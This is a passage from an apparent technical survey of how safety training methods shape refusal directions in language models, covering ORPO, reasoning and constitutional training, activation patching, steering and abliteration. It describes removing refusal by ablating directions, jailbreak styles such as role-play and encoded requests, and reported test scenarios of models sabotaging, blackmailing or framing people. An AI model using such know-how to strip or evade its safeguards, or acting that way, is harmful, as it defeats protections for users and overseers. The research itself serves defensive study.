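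The gate heads had small effects on their own. In Qwen, replacing the gate's activation closed only 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and control prompts. In Phi, switching off the gate reduced refusals from 33 out of 33 to 32, as judged by human raters, while switching off ten heads spread over several layers reduced them to 8. In a similar test on several groups of heads in Gemma, refusals fell only from 30 out of 30 to 29, by an automatic count. Evidently, a refusal that lies mainly along one direction can still depend on many heads that write to it.

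Frank also screened nine larger or newly added models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads in all of them. He did not test whether later heads depended on these candidates. The candidates' positions varied widely. In Gemma 2, the leading candidate was halfway through the network in the 2-billion-parameter model and 90% of the way through in the 9-billion-parameter model. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models that Frank compared, the leading candidate was proportionally deeper in the larger model.

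The twelve models therefore provide much stronger evidence of similar function than of similar location. This evidence can't establish that refusal training produced the similarity, because the models differ in pretraining and architecture as well as post-training, and Frank had no comparison model that had learned to refuse by a markedly different method.

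## Imitation, reasoning and preference training compared on the same models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first method trains a model to imitate written refusals, the second trains it to imitate a piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the third trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. They applied each method to each pretrained model, producing nine trained models, so they could check whether a difference in refusal is associated with the training objective or the underlying model.

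### The three objectives

The supervised version is trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its data come from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), which combined 16,000 everyday requests from the public Alpaca dataset with 4,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning uses the same requests and the same kind of loss, but puts an explanation before each answer. To produce the explanations, Hu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each request with its finished answer and asked for first-person reasoning that leads from one to the other. For a harmful request, this had to cover what is harmful about it and why to decline. If $z$ is the explanation and $y$ the answer, the loss is

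$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(z_t \mid q, z_{<t}) \; - \; \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid q, z, y_{<t})$$

GPT-4o wrote every explanation to fit an existing answer, and the loss does not measure whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a more elaborate method, also teaches the model written safety rules to reason about.

Hu and colleagues wanted to add reasoning because they had found little sign that ordinary refusals depend on it. When they switched off the attention heads in Llama 2 7B that were most informative about reasoning questions, accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but the share of safe responses fell only from 100% to 99.6%. The harmful requests were undisguised, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning helps a model recognize disguised ones.

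The third objective is odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to correct a side effect of imitation. When they trained a small model only on the preferred answers in a preference dataset, the rejected answers became more likely as well. ORPO keeps the imitation loss on the preferred answer $y^+$ and adds a penalty that compares it with the rejected answer $y^-$:

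$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+ \mid q)}{\text{odds}(y^- \mid q)}\Big), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid q) = \frac{P(y \mid q)}{1 - P(y \mid q)}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, so long answers are not at a disadvantage, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $P$ is 0.5 for a refusal and 0.2 for a harmful answer, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and their ratio is 4. Since $\sigma(\log 4)$ is 4/5, the penalty before weighting is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. It would be 0.69 if the two answers were equally likely. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen reference model and no earlier supervised stage, so it can start from a pretrained model, as the other two objectives do.

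However, the ORPO models were trained on different data from the others. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the 4,000 safety examples with the original BeaverTails data and obtained 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the other objectives. With the same batch size and number of passes, that is about 260 training steps instead of about 470. They also don't mention any Alpaca requests in the ORPO set. If it had none, the ORPO models were trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts as the others and no general instruction data.

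### Attacks and over-refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested each version on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT (60 direct requests and 60 prompts in each of six jailbreak styles). They used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. To measure over-refusal, they searched the answers to 250 safe prompts from XSTest for refusal phrases.

| Model | Version | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
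|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pretrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Pretrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
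| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The ORPO version let through the fewest attacks on both benchmarks in every model, although it beat the reasoning version by just two prompts on StrongREJECT in Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues say in their summary that reasoning reduced attacks the most, but these figures contradict that. ORPO also produced less over-refusal than supervised training in every model.

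Averaged over the three models, reasoning reduced the rate of successful attacks from 24.2% to 6.3% on StrongREJECT, but only from 42.4% to 40.2% on WildJailbreak. In one of Llama's failures, its written reasoning went wrong. When asked for coded political misinformation, the model reasoned that creative and persuasive content is not harmful, declared the request safe and wrote the posts.

ORPO's advantage may come from its data as much as its loss, because only the ORPO versions were trained on harmful answers marked as worse. The advantage also may not extend to other kinds of preference training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing chat models on ordinary tasks with six objectives, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers for both DPO and ORPO. When Llama 3.1 8B was given large amounts of maths training, DPO left it among the most vulnerable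 to jailbreaks, while ORPO left it the least vulnerable.

Nguyen and colleagues did not train a model on both reasoning and preferences. Hu and colleagues did, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and using a variant of DPO that weights the reasoning and the final answer separately. Across their jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded on average 9.2% of the time after supervised safety training, 5.4% after adding reasoning and 0.8% after adding preferences as well. Reasoning and preference training can evidently reinforce each other's effects on behaviour, but Hu and colleagues did not look for a refusal direction in these models.

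### How far the refusal directions moved

For every version, Nguyen and colleagues computed a direction at each layer as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, using 256 pairs. They then compared two versions of the same model by the cosine similarity of their directions at each layer.

In all three models, each objective moved the refusal direction away from the pretrained model's direction and from those produced by the other two objectives. The supervised and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning direction, but the degree of similarity varied by model and layer. In Gemma, all three directions drew closer in layers 13 to 21, and the similarity between the supervised and ORPO directions then declined slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the supervised and ORPO directions drew closer in the middle layers. Convergence was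 weakest in Llama.

Noise from the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain these gaps. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts and recomputed the directions, the new directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the originals, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. However, they trained each version only once, so it is unknown how much the directions would differ between two supervised versions trained with different random seeds.

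Nguyen and colleagues also measured the size of the difference in means at each layer. They divided its length by the average length of the activations at that layer, because activations grow as they pass through the network. A difference of length 5 counts as 0.25 where the average activation length is 20, and as 0.05 where it is 100. In Qwen, this relative size peaked between layers 22 and 30 for the supervised and ORPO versions and then declined, while for the reasoning version it rose gradually towards the end of the network. Llama's reasoning version showed the same gradual rise, but Nguyen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether Llama's ORPO version has a clear peak. In Gemma, the ORPO version had its largest values in late layers.

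They take the gradual rise as a sign that reasoning spreads refusal through the network, but the rise may also reflect the format of the answers. An ordinary refusal usually starts with "I", so the model has to be ready to refuse by the end of the prompt. Gemma's reasoning version opens with "The question" whether someone asks how to make a bomb or where to buy a can of Coke, so it can decide later. A difference in means taken at the end of the prompt might then be small and point in a different direction, even if refusal looks ordinary once the model has written its reasoning.

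The reasoning-trained version of Llama often refuses blunt requests, like those used to compute the directions, without writing any reasoning first. Its refusal direction still differs from those of the other two versions, so reasoning training probably changed more than how its responses begin.

### Patching, exact and approximate

A refusal direction does not show which parts of the network produce it. To find these, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, which transplants activations from one run of a model into another:

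1. Run the model on a harmless prompt and save the activation of one layer or component.
2. Run the model on the paired harmful prompt, but replace that activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the replacement weakens the model's preference for refusing.

They measured this preference, $L$, as the score of the most likely refusal token minus the score of the most likely compliance token. The effect of a patch is

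$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Suppose $L$ is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. A patch that lowers it from 6 to 3.5 has an effect of −2.5/−10 = 0.25, so it moves the model a quarter of the way to its behaviour on the harmless prompt. A patch that raises $L$ to 7 has an effect of −0.1, so the component had been reducing refusal. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring a difference in scores, partly because this can detect such components.

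Patching in this direction tests whether a component is necessary for refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it can miss components that back each other up. If either of two heads is enough to cause a refusal, replacing the activations of only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Patching activations from the harmful run into the harmless one would reveal both heads, because each can cause a refusal on its own.

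Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of $L$:

$$\text{estimated change in } L = (h_{\text{harmless}} - h_{\text{harmful}}) \cdot \nabla_{h} L$$

where $h$ is the component's activation and the gradient comes from the harmful run. This treats $L$ as a straight line. If replacing an activation changes it by 2 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated change is 1, even if the true curve flattens out halfway.

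The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found only a weak relation, with an R² of 0.27. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the method misses important components. Attention can be saturated, so that a small change has almost no effect while a full replacement would have a large one, and positive and negative effects can cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring each estimate's reliability and correcting the doubtful ones.

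Nguyen and colleagues patched the residual stream at every layer and kept the five layers with the largest effects. They used attribution patching to choose five attention heads within those layers, then measured the exact effects of these heads and of the MLPs in the five layers. They did not measure the exact effect of any head that attribution patching wrongly ranked low.

The search is also biased towards late layers. Replacing activations had the largest effects there in all nine models, but a late activation already contains the results of earlier layers, so replacing it replaces those results too. Almost any behaviour would give a similar pattern. The components that the search found may therefore express a refusal that earlier layers had already determined.

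### Attention heads and MLPs

In the supervised version of Llama, the most influential component was attention head 25 in layer 30, with an effect of −0.33. In the reasoning version it was the MLP in layer 31, with an effect of +0.90, and in the ORPO version the effects were spread over several MLPs. Head 25 had a smaller effect in these two versions, −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the supervised version as dominated by attention heads and link this to its weakness against jailbreaks. But the negative sign means that head 25 opposes refusal, and their measurements show that it did so less under the other two objectives. The measurements therefore don't show that supervised training concentrated Llama's refusals in one head.

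In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three objectives. In the ORPO version, for example, the MLP in layer 32 had an effect of +0.48, compared with +0.19 for the strongest head. The most influential MLP opposed refusal in the reasoning version (−0.36) but promoted it in the other two. Gemma's reasoning version also relied mainly on MLPs, and the strongest one opposed refusal (−0.44). MLPs therefore had the largest effects in the reasoning versions of all three models, but the strongest one promoted refusal in Llama and opposed it in Qwen and Gemma.

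Part of this contrast between heads and MLPs comes from the size of the units. Each layer has only one MLP, while it has 32 attention heads in Llama and Qwen and 16 in Gemma. Patching all of a layer's heads together would give a fairer comparison.

Gemma's supervised and ORPO versions had no dominant component, and each of the ten heads and MLPs tested had an effect between +0.24 and +0.47. Nguyen and colleagues accurately call this encoding uniform, but their claim that it is also redundant is doubtful, because replacing one component would have little effect if others could fully do its job. The ten effects also add up to at least 2.4, so they can't be separate shares of a single total. The components seem instead to depend on one another, so that damaging any of them weakens refusal. Partial redundancy remains possible, since Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components usually compensate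 for only part of a loss.

These rankings vary in reliability. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new rankings of Gemma's components correlated with the original ranking at 0.93 on average for the reasoning version, but only 0.45 for the supervised version and 0.39 for ORPO. Such low correlations are expected when many effects are similar in size. In Qwen, the average correlation was at least 0.79 under every objective. The models' answers also vary. Between two runs of Gemma's ORPO version under matched conditions, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

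### What follows the objective and what follows the model

The best evidence that the training objective has an effect is that the supervised and ORPO directions were the most similar pair in all three models. If every pair were equally likely to be the most similar, the same pair would be closest in all three models one time in nine. That isn't strong evidence alone, but reasoning training also differed from the other two methods in its gradual rise in Llama and Qwen and in the change in leading components.

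Attack success on WildJailbreak depended more on the training objective than on the model. The average success rate ranged from 14.7% to 42.4% across objectives and from 28.7% to 38.3% across models. The model's effect on over-refusal varied by objective. With ORPO, the over-refusal rate was similar in every model, between 31.6% and 34.4%, while with reasoning training it ranged from 0.8% in Gemma to 42.8% in Llama.

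The amount of training may determine whether the starting model or the training objective has more influence on the result. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that after training on 25,000 tokens, models resembled other versions of the same starting model in safety and ability, whatever the objective. By 400,000 tokens, models trained with the same objective had begun to resemble one another, even when their starting models differed.

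Which attacks work seems to depend heavily on the pretrained model. After supervised training, Llama and Gemma still often failed against attacks that reframe a request. Role-play prompts, for example, succeeded 65% of the time against Llama. Qwen was more vulnerable to encoded requests, such as text with the vowels removed, which accounted for 11 of the 16 StrongREJECT prompts that got past its ORPO version. This weakness predates all three kinds of refusal training. The pretrained Qwen already failed on more than 70% of the prompts in each of the two encoded styles, and these made up most of its 140 failures. Nguyen and colleagues connect the weakness to Qwen's reliance on MLPs, but no experiment tested whether the MLPs cause it.

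### Steering the trained models

Nguyen and colleagues next tried to correct the models by steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations. They compared steering at two sets of five layers. The first set had the largest difference in means in relative terms, and they associate it with recognising harm. The second set had the largest patching effect, and they associate it with carrying out the refusal.

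Steering towards refusal worked better at the recognition layers. In Gemma's reasoning version, it reduced successful attacks from 36.0% to 17.2% there, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% at the execution layers. The comparison may be uneven, because the steering vector appears to be the difference in means divided by the average activation length. The recognition layers are by definition where this normalized difference is largest, so they would have received a stronger push at the same nominal strength.

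The side effects of steering depended on the model. Gemma's scores on 200 MMLU questions stayed roughly level. Qwen's supervised version fell from 59% to 30% with strong steering at the recognition layers, but stayed level with steering at the execution layers. Llama's supervised version fell from 35.5% to zero. Guessing would score about 25% on four-choice questions, so a score of zero suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it can't show which knowledge was lost.

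Small changes in these scores mean little. At a steering strength of zero, which should leave the model unchanged, Qwen's ORPO version scored 49.5% in one set of runs and 57% in the other.

### The proposed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue from these results that safe refusal should meet three criteria, and that none of the objectives they studied meets all three. Refusal should be distributed, so that it doesn't depend on a few components. It should be separable from capability, so that steering towards safety doesn't damage other abilities. And it should be correctable through small, local changes, such as an edit to one component.

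Gemma's ORPO version is nearly a counterexample. Its refusal and that of Gemma's supervised version were the most evenly distributed, and its MMLU score stayed between 44% and 47% when it was steered in either direction. Steering it away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while successful attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen's supervised version, the same kind of steering reduced over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised successful attacks from 31.2% to 39.6%.

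Nguyen and colleagues call the reasoning versions partly correctable based on the results of steering whole layers, and by that standard Gemma's ORPO version is correctable too. It fails if correction has to work through one component, because steering a single attention head raised over-refusal slightly, from 30.8% to 33.2%. Llama adds little evidence on single components, because the tool for steering heads disrupted its output even at a strength of zero.

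Nguyen and colleagues also count drawbacks that fall outside their criteria. They fault reasoning for making answers longer and more expensive. They also say ORPO fails on separability because it over-refuses, although they define separability by how steering affects capability. These drawbacks are real, but they don't show that gaining one of the three properties means losing another.

If refusal depends a little on many components, changing one of them can't alter it much. Changing several components or a whole layer could still correct over-refusal, but a small change that fixes over-refusal might also weaken refusal of harmful requests.

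### Limits of the comparison

All the models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues also left out online reinforcement learning, a method many developers use, in which a model learns from rewards for answers it generates during training. They excluded it because each model would then have trained on different data, which would have made the comparison less clean.

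More importantly for the question of how easily refusal can be removed, they steered with the refusal directions and never fully ablated them. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can leave part of the refusal component in place. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often each version complies with harmful requests after ablation, and we can't infer this from the differences between the directions. Ablating each version's refusal direction in that version and in the other two, as Du and colleagues did with two chat versions of Llama, would show how resistant each version is and how much of its refusal it shares with the others.

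## Constitutional and AI-feedback training, and refusals that give reasons

Preference training requires judgments about which answers are better, and developers have usually paid people to make those judgments on questions of harm. Constitutional AI instead uses a language model that works from written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional AI*. They also wanted a model that explains its objections to harmful requests, because their earlier models gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Using AI feedback and training a model to explain its objections are separate changes, and they suggest different things about how the resulting model represents refusal.

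### From written principles to a reward

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will often comply with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues give it a prompt meant to elicit a harmful answer, then ask it to criticise its answer and rewrite it to remove the harm. In their example, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and rewrites it to advise against the idea for those reasons. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

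The training answers do not include the critiques. Large models revised their answers almost as well when told to revise without writing a critique first, and many of their critiques were inaccurate or overstated.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, labelled A and B, along with a principle for choosing the less harmful one. The probabilities it gives to the two labels become a target for a preference model:

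$$p = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(s_A - s_B) - (1-p)\log\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the preference model's scores for the two answers. If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, then $p$ is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when $s_A$ exceeds $s_B$ by log 3 (about 1.1). With a target of 1, training would keep pushing the scores apart without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded targets than from targets of 0 or 1. When they had the feedback model generate step-by-step reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for every choice, so they restricted $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.6.

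The preference model also learns from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the method removes human labels only for harm. The last step, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards the chat model for answers that the preference model scores highly.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. But Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, under instructions that tended to reward evasion. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the labels' source from the effect of the labelling criteria.

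The principles can be very short. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a 175-billion-parameter model on AI judgements of what is best for humanity. It was almost as harmless as a model trained with principles about specific harms.

### Reasons in Anthropic's later training

Anthropic has since moved from short principles to long explanations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. According to Anthropic, the earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, whereas this one gives reasons for its principles and keeps fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as requests for serious help with a bioweapons attack. Claude models use the document to generate several kinds of training data, including conversations in which it is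 relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings resemble the AI feedback of 2022, but much of the other training data is of a new kind.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the current training sequence. The model first trains on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. It then goes through supervised training on high-quality conversations, followed by reinforcement learning in varied settings.

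One of their experiments directly tested the effect of including reasons in the training data. They invented scenarios in which the model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 only on transcripts in which it avoided them. This reduced misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to the scenarios with extra instructions that encouraged ethical deliberation, and removed the instructions before training. Misconduct then fell to about 3%. The model behaved well in both datasets, so the additional reduction probably came from the visible explanations. The researchers had turned off the model's separate hidden reasoning. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but not ordinary harmful requests.

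Reasons made much less difference in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). The researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that shared the same rules but justified them differently or not at all. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules weakened the models' good behaviour to a similar extent whichever constitution they had learned. This may not conflict with Anthropic's result, because Khursheed and colleagues varied the justification in the constitution, while Kutasov and colleagues varied how much ethical reasoning appeared in the example answers. The fullest justification Khursheed and colleagues tried was also odd, since it derived the rule against harm from America's interest in leading in AI.

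### Two opposed predictions

None of these experiments examined a refusal direction. The two predictions that follow are inferences from how the training works, not published findings.

On the first, constitutional training should leave much the same internals as ordinary preference training. The reward reaches the chat model as a single number, $r(q, y)$, for each request and answer. Leaving out refinements, reinforcement learning changes the model along

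$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(q,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid q) \,\big]$$

and nothing in this expression depends on who supplied the labels. Two preference models that gave every answer the same score would train the chat model identically. Bai and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as identical to the version with human feedback except for the labels. One would then expect a refusal direction whose removal disables most refusals, though the details could vary, as they did between ORPO-trained models from different families.

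The second prediction assumes that the scores differ, which is likely because the principles and the revised answers favour explanations. Bai and colleagues report that their final model was "virtually never evasive". An explanation can open with the subject of the request, as the wifi revision does with the word "Hacking". More varied openings might spread refusal over more directions, but Labunets's result on first tokens implies that even a fairly common stock opening limits this effect. If half of all refusals begin with "I", the stable rank of the first tokens is only 2, no matter how much the other openings or the reasons later in the answer vary.

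Two other findings give reason to doubt the second prediction. When Bai and colleagues trained their models with too much reinforcement learning, the models began adding set phrases to most of their answers to harmful prompts, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Even when a model refuses in varied ways, the same mechanism may control those refusals. Joad and colleagues computed eleven directions, which had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused.

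The predictions conflict only when AI labels and explained refusals go together, but human raters can also reward explanations, and a constitution can be written to favour curt refusals. A good test would train four versions of one pretrained model, one for each combination of label source (human or AI) and preferred refusal style (explained or curt). It would then compare how many directions a researcher has to remove from each version before it stops refusing.

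### No direct measurement found

Searches of the research literature turned up no measurement of a refusal direction in a model trained with constitutional AI, though one may exist.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) found that the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 with an internal axis for constitutional priorities, at selected layers. Removing the refusal direction preserved most of the axis's power to predict violations, so the two overlap but are not the same. However, Qwen2.5-7B isn't known to have learned refusal from a constitution, so this result about how a chat model represents priorities doesn't show what constitutional training does.

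Anthropic's researchers can examine Claude itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A study on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread used 129 two-choice questions to investigate why the same model withholds correct answers from users who state a harmful intent. But studying one production model can't isolate the effect of its constitution, because that would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on human labels.

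Open models are more promising. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the 2022 recipe to a version of Olmo-3-7B that had already been through supervised training. The resulting model was a baseline for their own method, Reflect-Reasoning, which trains a model to draft an answer, criticise the draft against whatever principles the prompt contains, and revise it. A judge model preferred Reflect-Reasoning's answers to those of the constitutional baseline in 77.1% of comparisons when both models had the principles in their prompts, and in 76.8% when only the Reflect-Reasoning model did. These figures measure how well answers follow unfamiliar principles, so they are weak evidence about refusal.

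Bell and colleagues classified refusals, but not those of the constitutional baseline. Across five models, 7.5% of refusals after Reflect-Reasoning training were blunt, with no explanation or alternative, compared with 18.1% for the original models given the same principles. The total number of refusals hardly changed (3,179 against 3,224). Each original model and its trained version therefore differ much more in how they refuse than in how often, which makes the pair a good candidate for measuring how explanations affect a refusal direction. Drafting would complicate the measurement, because the model can refuse in the draft, the final answer, or both.

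### Refusals that begin with an overview

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with measured internals, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. "Abliteration" is a popular name for directional ablation, usually applied to a model's weights. They suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic, so they had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical rationale. They then fine-tuned three existing chat models on these examples and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

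They chose each model's refusal direction much as Arditi and colleagues had, keeping the direction whose removal reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The test set contained 550 harmful questions. The last column of the table below gives the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation at the end of the network, before and after ablation.

| Model | Version | Refusal before ablation | Refusal after | Coherent answers after | Distance between averages |
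|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 112 → 83 |
| | Extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 75 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 101 → 67 |
| | Extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 80 → 72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 76 → 47 |
| | Extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 75 → 65 |

The difference in refusal after ablation is very large, and a second judge gave similar figures for the extended versions, between 89.3% and 94.6%. The Llama figure may be inflated, because about 11% of that model's answers were incoherent after ablation, and the judge, which sorted answers into safe and unsafe, could have counted these as refusals. Even if none of them were refusals, the model would still refuse about four times as often as the ablated original.

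Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions, but they did not measure the number of dimensions. Their evidence is that ablation brought the harmful and harmless averages less close together in the extended versions. Llama fits this explanation poorly because, after ablation, its extended version refused far more than its original version even though its averages were closer together (a distance of 61 against 83). Distances in separately trained models may not be comparable, in which case they can't explain much about the refusals.

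A simpler explanation is that the refusal happens later, as with Gemma's reasoning version. An extended refusal opens with a neutral overview, so a direction computed from the prompt could miss whatever produces the explicit refusal a few sentences later. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, likewise describe the method as dispersing refusal across token positions, and note that its evaluation used only the difference-in-means estimate. Computing a direction just before the explicit refusal, or searching for an optimised one, would help to show whether refusal is dispersed or still depends on a single direction that the estimate missed.

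The experiment also didn't include a version fine-tuned on the same prompts with short refusals, so part of the resistance to ablation might come from additional refusal training, whatever form the refusals take. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model provides some evidence for this, since its refusals also became hard to ablate after fine-tuning on written refusals.

Training on extended refusals resembles constitutional training mainly in that the refusals include explanations. It uses no AI preference model or reinforcement learning, and all three models had already learned to refuse in the ordinary way. The explanations also take a different form. In Bai and colleagues' wifi example, the objection comes in the first sentence of the revised answer, so a model trained on such answers still has to be ready to refuse at the start. If the extended versions were protected because they refuse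 later, constitutional training of that kind would provide less protection.

### Explanations in the pretraining data

Anthropic's training on constitutional documents teaches the model explanations before it learns to hold a conversation. Safety pretraining, in which developers change the pretraining text itself, is roughly similar. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B that differed in their pretraining data. The first used unfiltered text, and the second used only text that a classifier rated safe. The third added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary narratives. The fourth added tags marking harmful content to the third version's data, the fifth added example refusals instead, and the sixth combined everything.

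The study also included four ordinary chat models for comparison and an ablated copy of every model, for a total of 20 systems. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether the answers were refusals. Its judgements correlated at about 0.98 with those of human annotators on a subset of ten prompts.

The version trained on rewritten narratives refused more harmful prompts than any other before ablation, but answered many of them afterwards. Adding tags or example refusals made this drop in refusals smaller, and the version that combined all the methods had the smallest drop. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of their six versions used refusals alone, and adding refusals to the narratives made the model more resistant to ablation.

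Small differences between versions mean little because, with 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The study gives no error bars.

The direction they removed is also a problem. They describe centring the harmful and harmless activations separately, pooling them and taking the direction of greatest variation. Centring each group on its own average removes the difference between the averages, which is what the standard estimate measures. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the centred activations all lie along (1, −1), which is nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, (3, 4). Removing that direction reduces the distance between the two averages only from 5 to 4.95. If the code matches the description, a model could resist this ablation because the direction had little to do with refusal. That might be why Qwen3-14B lost no refusals.

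A poor direction can explain why a model kept refusing more easily than why it stopped, so the cases where models stopped refusing are more informative. The narratives-only version, which most resembles training on explanations, lost many of its refusals. This is weak evidence against the idea that reasons in the training text are enough to make refusal hard to remove. It is weak because Agnihotri and colleagues counted refusals without checking whether the remaining answers made sense, and because the rewritten passages explained why things are harmful without teaching the model to give those explanations when it refuses.

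## Adversarial training on prompts, embeddings and hidden activations

The methods described so far train a model mostly on plainly worded harmful requests. Jailbreaks alter the request, so adversarial training prepares the model by attacking it during training. At each step, an automated attacker searches for the change that would best defeat the model's refusal, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway.

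### The min-max objective

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard form of the method, which places one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the desired output, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change, of size at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation finds the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss under that change.

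This attacker is untargeted, since any departure from the desired output will do. People who attack a chat model usually want a particular harmful answer, $\hat{y}$. A targeted attacker therefore looks for the change $\delta^*$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely, and the training loss becomes

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x+\delta^*) \;+\; \log \pi(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*) \;-\; \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u)$$

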